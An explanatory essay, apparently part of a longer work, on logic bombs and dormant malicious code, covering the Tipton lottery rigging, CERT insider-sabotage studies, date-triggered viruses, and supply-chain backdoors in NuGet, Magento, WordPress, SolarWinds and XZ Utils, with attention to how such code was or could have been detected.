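Eddie Tipton wrote the software that picked winning numbers for several American lotteries. He was also in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa, which built number-generating computers and sold them to state lotteries. He added code that made the draws predictable on a few dates a year.

Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery* explains that the unaltered machine began with a Geiger counter, whose reading of the radiation in the air gave a long number called the seed. The Mersenne Twister algorithm then turned the seed into the winning numbers. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so the draw was only as random as the seed. Tipton's code replaced the Geiger counter's reading with a seed he could work out himself.

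According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the code did this only when three conditions held at once:

- It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. In most years these are 27 May, 23 November and 29 December, and in leap years they fall a day earlier.
- It was after 8 p.m.
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

The code then built its seeds from facts that Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and how many numbers the game drew. On the night before a suitable draw, he set a test computer to the date and time of the draw, ran the program repeatedly, and wrote down the results. For the Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010, he had only a few hundred combinations to cover instead of 10,939,383.

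Tipton first used the method on a Colorado draw in November 2005, when he gave his brother Tommy a legal pad full of numbers and told him to play them all. In December 2007 he gave his friend Robert Rhodes a set of index cards for Wisconsin's Megabucks game. Rhodes won and collected $783,257 after tax. Three years later Tipton gave Rhodes cards for another Megabucks draw. Rhodes told investigators that he had second thoughts while buying the tickets and played only some of the numbers, leaving out the set that won. The machine had produced rigged numbers that evening, but there was no suspicious winner.

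Wisconsin received its machines in autumn 2004 and retired them in autumn 2013, a period of about 940 Megabucks draws at two a week. Herb Delahanty, a consultant who analysed the machines for the state, identified four draws that met Tipton's conditions, all between December 2007 and December 2010. Four more draws fell on qualifying dates: 23 November 2005, 27 May 2006, 23 November 2011 and 26 May 2012. The first two may predate the code, because Tipton helped update the software in late 2007, but the complaint does not account for the other two. Even eight rigged draws would be less than 1% of the total.

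Draws were rigged in other states as well. The *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017), filed in the Iowa District Court for Polk County by a man who had bought $45 worth of tickets for the 2010 Hot Lotto draw, lists eight rigged draws in all. One of its dates must be wrong, because it puts a Megabucks draw on 27 May 2008, which was a Tuesday. The complaint gives the date as 27 May 2009, a Wednesday.

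### How the lottery code passed inspection

The association sent the code for new machines to outside experts for verification before a state put them into use. Wisconsin's analysts found that the file on the state's machines differed from the one the experts had received. Someone added the extra code after a lottery security firm had approved the generator, according to Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot-rigging scandal*, an Associated Press report.

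Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, points to the timing and assumes that the software misbehaved only after the audit was over, which would make the audit part of the trigger. The comparison in Wisconsin suggests a simpler explanation, that the auditors examined a different file.

Rhodes gave investigators a more elaborate version, which he said he had heard from Tipton. In this account, an outside auditor watched over a video link while Tipton turned the source code into a working program, but Tipton still substituted his own file, with exactly the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed. With simpler kinds of checksum, someone who can edit the file can also make the number match. Rhodes was a co-defendant repeating a friend's boast, so the details are doubtful.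 Forgrave reports only that the added code was too small to change the file's size much.

Whichever version is right, the machines were not running the software as it had been approved. As another precaution, officials tossed a coin before each Hot Lotto draw to choose between two machines. This protects against tampering with one machine but not against code copied onto both.

The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) had no part in the case, but its rules illustrate the routine checks on such machines. AGCO's *Software Random Number Generator* requires the numbers to pass statistical tests, such as whether each one comes up about as often as it should. Tipton's machines would have passed on almost any day of the year. AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* bans cheat code and "Easter eggs" (hidden jokes, like the Abba line in the "man" command) and provides for independent reviews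 of the source code. Tipton had not disguised his addition, so a reviewer could have found it, but only by reading the version in use.

A different test of the numbers would have exposed the code. If a tester had set a machine's clock to 9 p.m. on 29 December 2010 and run 1,000 draws, repeats would have appeared within the first few dozen, because only a few hundred combinations were available. A fair machine choosing among 10.9 million combinations has less than a 5% chance of producing any repeat in 1,000 draws. The tester would not have needed to suspect that date, because a lottery with two draws a week has about 104 draw dates a year, few enough to test them all.

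### From an unclaimed ticket to 21 lines of code

On December 23, 2010, a man in a hooded sweatshirt bought the winning Hot Lotto ticket at a shop in Des Moines. The winner had a year to claim the $16.5 million jackpot, but nobody did so for almost eleven months.

In November 2011 a lawyer from Quebec phoned the lottery with the ticket's correct serial number. He said he had been wearing a sports coat when he bought it, but the shop's video showed otherwise. He then admitted that he was acting for someone else. Less than two hours before the deadline for claiming the prize, a law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust in Belize. The lottery refused the claim because Iowa does not pay anonymous winners, and the lawyers withdrew it in January 2012.

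Officials now had good reason to distrust the claimant, but did not yet suspect the machine. As late as 2014 investigators did not know whether anyone had committed a crime. That October they released the video, and several people who had worked with Tipton recognised his voice. One was an employee of the Maine lottery, where Tipton had once spent a week auditing security.

Prosecutors suspected Eddie Tipton but had no code to examine. According to the state Supreme Court's opinion, FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, Iowa had wiped the two Hot Lotto machines when it retired them. Prosecutors suggested that Tipton had used a rootkit, software that takes control of a computer and conceals itself, and that it had later deleted itself. He had gone into the draw room on 20 November 2010 to adjust the machines' clocks for the end of daylight saving time. The security camera was faulty that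 day and recorded about one second in every minute. Colleagues in the room noticed nothing unusual, but testified that they relied on his expertise.

The jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, although the theory about the rootkit turned out to be wrong. Before the trial, a judge had noted that the association had no way to check for rootkits in 2010. The Iowa State University College of Engineering reported that the association has since added such a check. It might well have missed Tipton's code, which was part of the number generator's own software.

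After the trial, a caller told the prosecutor, Rob Sand, that Tipton's brother, Tommy, had also won a lottery. The FBI already knew about the win. According to the longer version of Forgrave's article in Artful Living, Tommy had tried in early 2006 to swap $450,000 in new banknotes for used ones. He told the FBI that he had won the money in Colorado and was hiding it from his wife, and that a friend had claimed the prize for him. The win was real, so the FBI closed the case, and nobody had reason to ask whether the draw had been fair.

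Sand's team searched the records of about 45,000 winning tickets for people connected with Tipton and found Rhodes's prize in Wisconsin. That state had stored its old machines without wiping them. Sand recalls in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022) that Sean McLinden, a forensic specialist, worked out from the machine-readable file what Tipton's code did. In January 2016, more than ten years after the Colorado draw, Sand received a 21-line plain-language version of part of the code.

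Delahanty then recreated the conditions of the four suspect draws on the original machines. Each time, the machines produced the numbers that had won. Like Olson's test at Omega, this showed that the code did what the analysts said it did, and it made coincidence hard to argue.

Tipton pleaded guilty in June 2017. He, his brother and Rhodes had to repay $2.2 million, according to FOX6's *Mastermind of lottery fraud admits he rigged jackpots*. Robinson (2022) reports in *Man Who Pleaded Guilty In Lottery Rigging Scandal Released After 5 Years* that he served five years of a sentence of up to 25.

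Iowa's Supreme Court overturned Tipton's earlier conviction for tampering. The state had three years to bring the charge but brought it four years after the draw. According to Justia's summary of *State v. Tipton*, the court refused the state an extra year because it had not shown that it investigated diligently. The time limit for prosecuting the author of hidden code can expire before anyone notices the code.

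### Who looked, and why

No scheduled inspection found the code in any of the cases whose discovery is known in detail. Programmers at General Dynamics and Fannie Mae came across it by accident. Medco's administrator found it while tracing an error, and Siemens found it when it needed to get into its files while Tinley was away. Lottery officials became suspicious because of a man's clothes. The first four discoveries depended on someone other than the author opening the right file, which months of normal running did not make more likely.

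Setting the clock forward on an isolated copy would have exposed some of these bombs. Tinley's spreadsheets failed about every three months, so a test with the date set a few months ahead should have triggered the failure. The same test should also have worked on the programs at General Dynamics and Fannie Mae, if the tester reached the right dates. At Medco it would probably have shown nothing until Lin repaired his code.

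Comparing files with approved copies would have worked better in two cases. It would have shown that Fannie Mae's morning script had grown by more than a page overnight, and that Wisconsin's lottery machines were not running the approved software. The method is less useful against someone whose job is to change the files. Lin maintained Medco's servers, so a report that he had edited a script would have looked like ordinary work. Siemens would have had a clean version to compare only if it had kept one from before Tinley added the bombs.

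Somebody also has to read the results. Wisconsin's lottery had security audits twice a year, and an official there remembered that Tipton was present for a few of them.

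## Surveys of insider sabotage and how it was discovered

Much of what researchers know about insider sabotage comes from CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service, examined 49 incidents in which an insider's main aim was to sabotage an organisation or harm a particular person. All happened in the United States between 1996 and 2002, in sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications and public health.

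The researchers found the incidents in news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own computer fraud investigations. They excluded insiders who mainly wanted money, so Tipton's lottery case would not have qualified even if it had fallen within the study's dates. For each incident, they read investigators' reports and court records, then answered several hundred questions about the insider, the methods and how the incident was discovered. They also interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecutors' offices, as well as one of the insiders.

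The study does not give a count of logic bombs, reporting only that "several" insiders used scripts, including logic bombs. In 39% of the incidents, the insider used at least one fairly sophisticated method, but that category includes flooding a network with traffic as well as writing scripts. In the other 61%, insiders relied on simple methods such as ordinary user commands, so the study's percentages mostly describe other kinds of sabotage.

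*Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) draws on a larger collection, CERT's database of more than 200 insider cases, which covers fraud and theft as well as sabotage. Fifteen of the cases involved programming techniques and six involved logic bombs, although the case summaries seem to describe seven. Only two of the 15 insiders worked as programmers.

The summaries omit names, but three match the Omega, Medco and UBS cases, and Keeney and colleagues also open their study with Omega. CERT's findings therefore rest partly on the same cases that were prosecuted, so any agreement between the two is weaker evidence.

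### What people noticed

In 63% of the 49 incidents, people detected the sabotage because of an irregularity in the system or its information, and in 42% because a system failed. Both were factors in 10%, so at least one led to detection in 95% of the incidents. With a logic bomb, such signs usually appear only after the payload has run.

Keeney and colleagues found that people other than security staff detected 71% of the sabotage incidents, including customers in 24% and supervisors in 20%. Sometimes administrators discovered the damage at the same time as customers who could not get into the system.

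Victims did not always find the malicious code as soon as it caused damage. After a reprimand, one administrator planted a time bomb that deleted all the files on three servers. An outside consultant spent five days helping the company recover, and two days later the servers lost their files again. On the second visit, the consultants finally found a script that ran at 3 a.m. every Wednesday.

Collins, Cappelli and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, updated the 2008 paper when CERT's database had grown to more than 700 cases. They found 49 that involved programming, by coincidence the same number as in the sabotage study. Other employees most often detected the activity, and system failure revealed it in only 20% of cases. That figure is probably lower because this group includes fraud and theft, and thieves usually want the system to keep working.

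### Code review and change control

Under change control, someone records each change to software already in use, and a second person approves it. Cappelli and colleagues thought this might have exposed the insiders' changes in all 15 of their cases before the code went into use. Some of the victims already had tools that logged changes, but either the tools let one person release software alone or nobody checked the logs for unauthorised changes.

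Sabotage sometimes involved only one or two lines of code, which left a reviewer little to find. A manager at a state agency disabled a single line that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function, and his fraud then went undetected for more than two years. A reviewer who looked only for suspicious additions would have missed the change. In another case, a programmer added two lines that made his employer's main product insert a stray letter "i" into customers' data, starting about five months after he left. He had submitted the change from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so the log attributed it to his boss.

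Keeney and colleagues also recommend regular integrity checks, but they note that somebody still has to review the reported changes by hand.

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, went back to the 49 sabotage incidents and modelled the 30 with enough information. (One published abstract gives 54, but the report describes 30.) In 87% of them, the organisation had failed to notice the insider's technical actions before the attack, such as creating a secret account or neglecting backups. They list several weaknesses, including that insiders could release code into live systems without anyone verifying it.

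The evidence for change control as a remedy is weaker than this suggests. Moore and colleagues say in a footnote that their case data do not support the effectiveness of the countermeasures they propose, because they could rarely obtain information about it. The recommendations are sensible, but they rest on expert judgement. Collins and colleagues go beyond the data when they write that CERT's measures would have prevented "many, if not all" of the attacks they cover.

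Moore and colleagues also suggest why checks lapse, in a pattern they call the trust trap. Managers who trust an employee monitor less carefully, or neglect monitoring when other work is pressing. The company then finds fewer signs of trouble, so managers conclude that the risk is low, trust the employee more, and monitor even less. The model is based on case files, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is, but it fits Omega well, where nobody supervised Lloyd's backups.

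### A logic bomb found by a routine review

CERT's figures are old. DTEX, which sells employee-monitoring software, described a more recent case in an advisory from 2025 or later. An engineer at a large, unnamed company had planted a script in Active Directory that would delete every user account once the engineer's own account was gone.

The company routinely reviewed the last 60 days of activity of anyone it had dismissed. Analysts first noticed that the engineer had used AI chatbots heavily, some of them for help reaching Active Directory. They then examined several virtual machines (simulated computers) the engineer had created and found the script on the first one. They ran it on an isolated system to confirm what it did, then searched the company's servers for similar code and found a copy in place.

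The engineer had already left, but the logic bomb had not gone off, presumably because the company had disabled the account without deleting it. The review examined the engineer's behaviour and reached the code only at the end. DTEX had no monitoring on the server, where the script had been since the week before the dismissal.

A routine check can catch a logic bomb in time, but one success doesn't show how often such reviews fail. DTEX also has an obvious interest in telling this story.

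### Eleven prosecuted cases compared

| Case | Dormancy period | Trigger | Did it go off? | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | At least 161 days, ignoring the author's rehearsals | First login after 30 July 1996 | Yes | Damage |
| UBS | About nine weeks, possibly up to four months | 9:30 a.m. on a Monday, March to May | Yes | Damage |
| Lance | At least four months | Not recorded | Yes | Damage |
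| Army Reserve | Two to four days | Not reported | Yes | Damage |
| Eaton | At least 36 days | Author's account disabled | Yes | Damage |
| General Dynamics | At most two months | Date and time | No | Chance reading |
| Medco | 203 days to the first activation, 456 to discovery | Date | Yes, but an error stopped the deletion | Search for the cause of a system error |
| Fannie Mae | Five days | Date | No | Chance reading |
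| Deutsche Morgan Grenfell (alleged) | Unknown: planted in 1996, found by February 2000 | Date | No | Other programmers found it; how is not reported |
| Siemens | About three months between failures | Date | Yes, repeatedly | Others opened the files while the author was away |
| Lottery machines | Unknown: found more than ten years after the first rigged draw | Certain dates, weekdays and hours | Yes, repeatedly | Suspicious claim for a prize |

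Five of the eleven cases were discovered because of damage, two through chance reading, and one during a search for a system error. None was found by a routine check. The other three do not fit any of these groups, and it is not known how the Deutsche Morgan Grenfell case was discovered.

That leaves ten cases with a known route of discovery, which is a very small sample. Even if routine checks accounted for a quarter of all discoveries, ten cases drawn at random would include none from a routine check about one time in eighteen. These cases are also far from a random sample.

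### The authors' own records

Several of the insiders had earned their employers' trust over many years. Lloyd had worked at Omega for eleven years and Lu at Eaton for about twelve. Tipton was responsible for his organisation's information security. The engineer in DTEX's account kept doing strong technical work until the dismissal.

Keeney and colleagues describe a database expert with more than four years of excellent reviews and a nomination for executive training. After her employer took no action on her complaints about male colleagues, her reviews declined and she was demoted. She resigned, and two months later used a shared account to delete crucial data. This Week Health's *Top executives exposed as key insider threats in cybersecurity study*, which summarizes research by the security analyst Michael Robinson, also reports that threats often come from high performers, though Robinson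 studied misconduct in general.

A good employment history was poor evidence that these insiders could be trusted, just as a clean log was poor evidence that their code was safe, because both records could predate the trigger. In 92% of the sabotage incidents, a specific event or series of events prompted the insider to act, most often a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. Ten good years without a demotion are poor evidence of how someone will react to one. The comparison is inexact because a logic bomb is malicious from the day someone plants it, whereas Lloyd may have been honest for most of his eleven years.

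Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the insiders had attracted attention for worrying behaviour before the sabotage, including lateness, arguments with co-workers and poor work, but only 31% had a disciplinary record. Moore and colleagues put the share with worrying behaviour at 97%, but they had selected incidents with enough information to model, and more detailed records are more likely to include complaints.

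Neither study compared these insiders with employees who behaved the same way but sabotaged nothing. Suppose a hypothetical company has 10,000 employees, including one saboteur, and a tenth of the others are late or quarrelsome in a given year. A list of everyone showing those signs would contain about 1,000 names and have an 80% chance of including the saboteur. At the company DTEX describes, managers were warned that the engineer might be about to leave, but they attributed this to a natural reaction to missing a promotion, which would have been the right explanation for most employees.

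### Logic bombs that never reach a court

A logic bomb leads to a court case only if it goes off or someone finds it, investigators recognise it as deliberate and trace it to its author, and a prosecutor brings charges. Some cases drop out at each stage. Companies may not report an incident because the damage was small, the evidence was weak or they feared bad publicity, and Keeney and colleagues warn that their 49 incidents may not be representative. Investigators can also trace a bomb to the wrong person. One insider in the Keeney study planted a logic bomb and forged a log entry to make it look as if his supervisor had downloaded it.

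CERT's wider collection is also limited largely to successful prosecutions. O'Reilly's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, from a book about CERT's research, describes more than 700 incidents and says that a US court found the insider guilty in every one. There must be some exceptions, since Collins and colleagues include a case that ended in a civil settlement.

Many more insider incidents occur than CERT's case files contain. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) cites a 2007 survey in which 49% of respondents had experienced at least one deliberate insider incident in the previous year. CERT's collection, which went back to 1996, then held about 250 cases. Both figures cover fraud and theft as well as sabotage.

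This selection probably underrepresents discoveries by routine checks the most. If a reviewer spots a logic bomb before it does any harm, the company may simply delete it and dismiss the author. Suppose that 100 logic bombs are discovered. Reviewers catch 80 of them before they do harm, and two of those lead to prosecutions. The other 20 are discovered through the damage they do, and ten of those lead to prosecutions. The court files would then hold twelve cases, ten of them discovered through damage, even though routine checks had caught four bombs out of five. Prosecutors do sometimes bring charges over a bomb that did no harm, as they did against Lauffenburger, Lin and Makwana, so the real imbalance may be smaller than in this example, but nobody knows its size.

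Court files cover only the logic bombs that someone has found, so they cannot show how many are still dormant. They also make dormancy periods look shorter than they are. A time bomb planted in 2020 with a ten-year delay, for example, will not appear in any court record before 2030 unless someone finds it first.

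## Dormant code in viruses, plug-ins and other distributed software

A logic bomb inside one company exists in only a few copies, often known only to its author. Software that spreads or sells widely reaches strangers, any of whom can reverse-engineer it. Most of what is known about dormant code in such software comes from engineers who did this. In many cases they learned what the code does but never found out who wrote it.

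### Viruses that waited for a date

A computer virus copies itself from one program or disk to another. If it wipes a computer as soon as it arrives, it destroys the machine it would use to make more copies, and the owner knows at once that something is wrong. A virus can avoid both problems by waiting. Suppose a virus starts on one computer, and every infected computer passes it on to one more each month. After a year, it will be on 4,096 computers. If it had wiped each machine within an hour, it would probably never have got past the first few.

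The Jerusalem virus, found at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in late 1987, infected programs on DOS, then the standard operating system for personal computers. On any Friday the 13th after 1987, it deleted each program the user tried to run. Local programmers had several months to write and distribute a removal tool before the first such date, 13 May 1988, partly because a bug in the virus exposed it early. Jerusalem failed to detect that it had already infected some programs, so it infected them repeatedly, adding about 1,800 bytes each time, until they were too big to run. It also slowed the computer noticeably about half an hour after loading.

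Analysts could learn what a virus would do on Friday the 13th without waiting for the date, because each copy of a virus has to contain the whole program, including the check for the trigger. An analyst with one copy can use a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code into instructions a specialist can read. In the Michelangelo virus, one of those instructions compared the month and day on the computer's clock with the number 0306, for 6 March. The virus doesn't mention the artist, but someone noticed that 6 March was his birthday. Moore's theorem applies to machines that can only be tested from the outside, so it doesn't protect a virus, whose code can be read by anyone with a copy.

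### Five million computers, or twenty thousand

The Michelangelo virus first appeared in 1991. It was stored in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, and it spread when someone started a computer with an infected floppy disk in the drive. An infected computer started normally on every date except 6 March. If someone started it on that date, the virus overwrote the beginning of the hard disk, where the computer keeps the information it needs to find its files.

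In the weeks before 6 March 1992, newspapers and television around the world warned about the virus. The figure they repeated most often was five million infected computers, an upper estimate attributed to John McAfee, who sold antivirus software. The usual estimate of how many computers lost data is 10,000 to 20,000, less than half of one per cent of the five million.

There are two explanations for the low final count, and both are probably partly true. The estimate of five million infected computers was a guess, because nobody had counted them, and the person who made it stood to gain from a high number. The warnings also led many people to buy a scanner and remove the virus, while others avoided the damage by leaving their computers off for the day or setting the clocks past the date. Each copy removed by 5 March made the prediction look less accurate afterwards. We can't tell from the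 final count how many of the predicted copies never existed and how many were deleted in time.

Chen Ing-hau wrote the CIH virus as a student in Taiwan. It began to spread in June 1998, and antivirus companies soon had copies and knew that the most common version would trigger on 26 April. Despite about ten months' warning, the virus damaged hundreds of thousands of computers in South Korea alone on 26 April 1999. It overwrote the beginning of the hard disk and, on some models, the contents of a chip that the computer needs to start up. Owners of those models had to replace the chip or the whole circuit board.

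CIH was harder to notice than Jerusalem because it split itself into pieces and put them in unused gaps inside a program, so an infected file stayed the same size. It also spread through trusted products, including some new IBM Aptiva computers that left the factory with it in March 1999, a month before the trigger date. By then, antivirus laboratories knew the date and scanners could easily find the virus, but this helped only people who ran an up-to-date scanner.

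### Two reasons a clean record can fail

In all three viruses, the harmful code was complete from the moment of infection. Much modern software, however, changes constantly through updates from its supplier. An update can add harmful code to a program that had none, which makes the program's past record misleading for a different reason.

Suppose a company has used a program for five years without trouble. If the program contained a logic bomb all along, the company has been observing the program it runs now, but never when the trigger condition was true. If a harmful update arrived yesterday, the company spent those five years observing a harmless program that it no longer runs. In the notation used for the greeting program, the company observed *B* while *c* was false in the first case, and observed *P* before receiving *B* in the second.

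The remedies also differ. Setting the clock forward during the fourth year could expose a time bomb already in the program, but not code that had yet to be written. To guard against a harmful update, the company would have to examine what changed and treat the new version as having no track record. Few users do this, because a program may update itself every week and most of the changes are fixes they want.

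### Packages set for 2027 and 2028

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that carried their payload from the beginning. Someone using the name "shanhai666" published them in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, the main public library for Microsoft's .NET programming system. Developers downloaded them 9,488 times.

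Most of the packages helped programs work with databases, and did so properly. Each had about 20 malicious lines among thousands of useful ones. The same person also published three harmless packages, so a developer who looked up the author would have found legitimate work.

The malicious code ran every time a program sent a query to its database. It compared the current date with a trigger date, which was 8 August 2027 in one package and 29 November 2028 in most of the others. Neither date has arrived yet. The code did nothing before its trigger date. After that date, it would draw a random number and, about one time in five, shut down the whole program without an error message.

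Pandya argues that the element of chance would make the attack look like a series of random bugs. This seems doubtful for a busy program. With a one-in-five chance of crashing at each query, a program lasts five queries on average, and by Pandya's own figures an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash in about three seconds. People would notice, because the shop would crash again a few seconds after every restart, and other programs using the same package would start crashing on the same day. The disguise would work better in a program that makes only a few queries a day. A long delay does hide the origin of the fault, because the developer who chose the package in 2024 may have left the company by 2027.

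Testing the database packages with the clock set to December 2028 would have exposed them quickly, because the chance of running 30 queries without a crash with that date set is below 1%.

The exception was Sharp7Extend, a package for communicating with the small Siemens computers that control factory machines. It contained a complete, unaltered copy of Sharp7, a respected package for the same job, and its name suggested an extension of it. Its crash code reversed the date check, so it shut programs down from the first day and stopped on 6 June 2028. A tester who set the clock to December 2028 would have seen crashes from the database packages but none from Sharp7Extend.

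Sharp7Extend also had a second payload. For the first 30 to 90 minutes after a program started, instructions to the factory machine went through normally. After that, about 80% of them silently failed, while the program reported success. A new speed setting might never reach a motor, for example, and a safety system might not switch on. The delay was long enough to outlast a short test, though the crashes would have made a tester suspicious before it ended. (The most famous story of sabotaged industrial software, that the CIA blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982 by planting faulty code in its controls, rests mainly on a former US official's memoir, and former Soviet officials dispute it.)

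Researchers at Socket, a company that sells tools for checking packages, found these packages by examining the code rather than by investigating a crash. Socket's scanner flagged both the malicious lines and the borrowed name. The company told NuGet on 5 November 2025, 21 months before the earliest of the delayed trigger dates. The packages were still available when Pandya's report came out the next day, but NuGet has since removed them, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. Removal stops new downloads but doesn't protect a company whose program already contains a copy. That program will go on working until the malicious code triggers in 2027 or 2028, unless somebody checks and finds it first.

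### The shop extensions that waited for a visitor

Hidden code in a group of online shops went unnoticed for longer. The shops ran on Magento, a system for building online stores, and used extensions from outside suppliers for features such as pop-ups and cookie notices. *Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025), by Sansec, a security company that specialises in online shops, reports that someone broke into the servers of three suppliers, Tigren, Meetanshi and Magesolution, and altered the extensions that customers downloaded. Sansec counted 21 altered packages, published between 2019 and 2022, though its list has 22 entries.

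The added code looked like a licence check, which is normal in a paid product. One part accepted a "licence file" from outside, and another ran whatever the file contained, which gave the sender control of the shop. Anyone could send a file to the 2019 versions, but later versions required a secret key.

This was a backdoor, not a logic bomb. No date would have triggered it, so changing the system clock in a test would not have revealed it. Customers' purchases would not have triggered it either, so a shop could have taken a million orders between 2019 and 2025 without ever testing the false licence check.

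Sansec found that attackers had been using the backdoor since at least 20 April 2025, and estimated that between 500 and 1,000 shops were running it. One belonged to a company worth $40 billion. The attacks led to the code's discovery, and Sansec credits a colleague, Alexandra Zota, with discovering the first abuse. Yet the backdoor was written in PHP, which web servers store as readable text, so any of the shops could have opened the file and read it at any time.

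It is unclear why the attackers waited up to six years, and Sansec found the delay strange. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Andrew Henwood, who founded a security company, as suggesting that either someone had planned very far ahead or the attackers forgot about the backdoor and somebody recently rediscovered it. The attackers may also have used it earlier and less noticeably. Sansec's date is the first use it could establish, and an intruder who only wanted to copy customer records would have had no reason to disrupt the shop.

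At first, Tigren told Sansec that it had not been hacked, and Meetanshi admitted that someone had broken into its server but said its software was untouched. Magesolution didn't reply. Altered packages were still available on Tigren's and Magesolution's websites on 30 April.

Two of them later changed their accounts. Tigren told The Stack that it had found the backdoor, with Sansec's help, in an old version of one extension and had removed it from its site. Meetanshi confirmed that attackers had put malicious code into some of its products in a 2019 break-in. It said it had released new versions within six to twelve months, and that most customers had since installed them.

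If Meetanshi is right about this, the customers most at risk were those who had not updated for about five years. Their extensions had worked without trouble all that time, which is a common reason not to update.

### The plug-ins that changed hands

In April 2026, a backdoor in plug-ins affected sites that ran on WordPress, a widely used system for building websites. Plug-ins add features to WordPress. Some accounts say the backdoor lay dormant in about 30 of them for eight months, while others say a new owner corrupted old, legitimate plug-ins. Both are accurate, but they describe different periods in the plug-ins' history.

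Austin Ginder, who maintains websites for clients, gives the fullest reconstruction in anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*. One client's site had used the plug-in Countdown Timer Ultimate since January 2019, and Ginder had 939 saved snapshots to compare. For years, a module in the plug-in only collected usage statistics, with the site owner's permission.

The plug-in's developers, a team in India, put their whole business up for sale in late 2024 after their income fell by more than a third. A buyer who gave the name "Kris" bought it for a six-figure sum in early 2025. On 8 August 2025, the new owner's account released its first update, which added 191 lines of code to the statistics module that let a remote server run any command on the website, but the release note described the update as a compatibility check with a recent version of WordPress.

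The remote server sent no such command for the next 240 days. It began sending the payload on 5 and 6 April 2026.

On the site in Ginder's example, the plug-in did no harm from January 2019 to August 2025 because it contained nothing harmful, and none from then until the following April because nobody had yet sent the command. The site's owner could have noticed the change only by reading the update. Wordfence (2026), a security company that keeps records of flaws in WordPress plug-ins, also attributes the backdoor to the sale.

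Ginder worked out when the attack happened by comparing the size of a settings file in daily backups. The file was still about 3,345 bytes in the early hours of 6 April, as it had been for months, but a day later it was 9,540 bytes. The added code created spam links and fake pages that the website showed only to Google's indexing program, so the owner and ordinary visitors saw the same site as before.

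The client learned about the problem from a security notice on the site's control panel. WordPress.org, which distributes the plug-ins, had closed all 31 of the seller's plug-ins on 7 April, at most two days after the attack began. Ginder does not explain what alerted WordPress.org. The next day, WordPress.org forced an update onto every affected site. The update disabled the backdoor but left the spam in the settings file, so a site owner who saw a working website afterwards could easily have believed that the problem was fixed.

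Sales like this had been abused before. In 2017, according to anchor.host, a buyer paid $15,000 for a plug-in with 200,000 installations and used it to insert advertisements for payday loans. In 2026, WordPress.org still had no procedure for reviewing a change of owner or telling users about one, so a buyer acquired a plug-in's reputation along with its code.

An attacker can also compromise a plug-in without buying it. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* reports that in the same week, someone compromised Smart Slider 3 Pro, a plug-in with more than 800,000 installations, through its update system.

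### SolarWinds and its two weeks of silence

The best-known attack through an update also included a waiting period. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, got into the system that turned SolarWinds's source code into the finished product. As the company built each new version, the intruders' software replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original.

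A SolarWinds programmer who read the stored source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong with it. The company digitally signed the finished update, which proved that the file came from SolarWinds but not that SolarWinds knew what was in it. In Wisconsin's lottery, too, the code on the machines differed from the code that experts had approved.

Affected updates went out from March 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed one. The hidden code then did nothing for a random period of 12 to 14 days. Before contacting its operators, it also checked for the tools that security analysts use, and remained inactive if it found them. Careful organisations often test an update on a spare computer before using it everywhere, but a week-long test would have shown only a normal program. Automated systems that run a suspicious file for a few minutes were even less likely to detect the hidden code.

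The intruders later broke into a small share of those customers, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. For the rest, Orion kept working for months with an unused backdoor.

One of the customers they did pursue was FireEye, a security company. In late 2020 someone there noticed a second phone registered to confirm logins on an employee's account. The employee knew nothing about it when asked. FireEye followed the intruders' trail back to Orion and published its findings in December, almost nine months after the first affected update. Its staff had not noticed Orion itself doing anything suspicious. An intruder exposed the attack by registering the phone while using the access, long after Orion had been compromised.

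### XZ Utils and half a second

In 2024, hidden code in XZ Utils was discovered because of its own behavior, before anyone is known to have used it. XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, and almost every Linux system includes it. One volunteer maintained it for years. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, and by 2023 had earned the authority to publish new versions.

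Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 two weeks later. Both contained a backdoor into SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. On some Linux systems, SSH loads part of XZ Utils when it starts. Anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on such a computer without a password, while SSH behaved as usual for everyone else.

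The author hid most of the code in files that looked like damaged samples for testing the compression tools. The instructions for unpacking it were only in the bundle people downloaded to build the software, not in the public source code repository, where other programmers would normally look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring small changes in its speed and needed the computer to be otherwise idle. Freund noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund also remembered some odd error messages from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. After tracing both problems to XZ Utils, Freund published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first affected version.

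At that point the new versions had mainly reached the test editions of Linux systems such as Debian and Fedora. A few months later they would probably have been on a very large number of servers.

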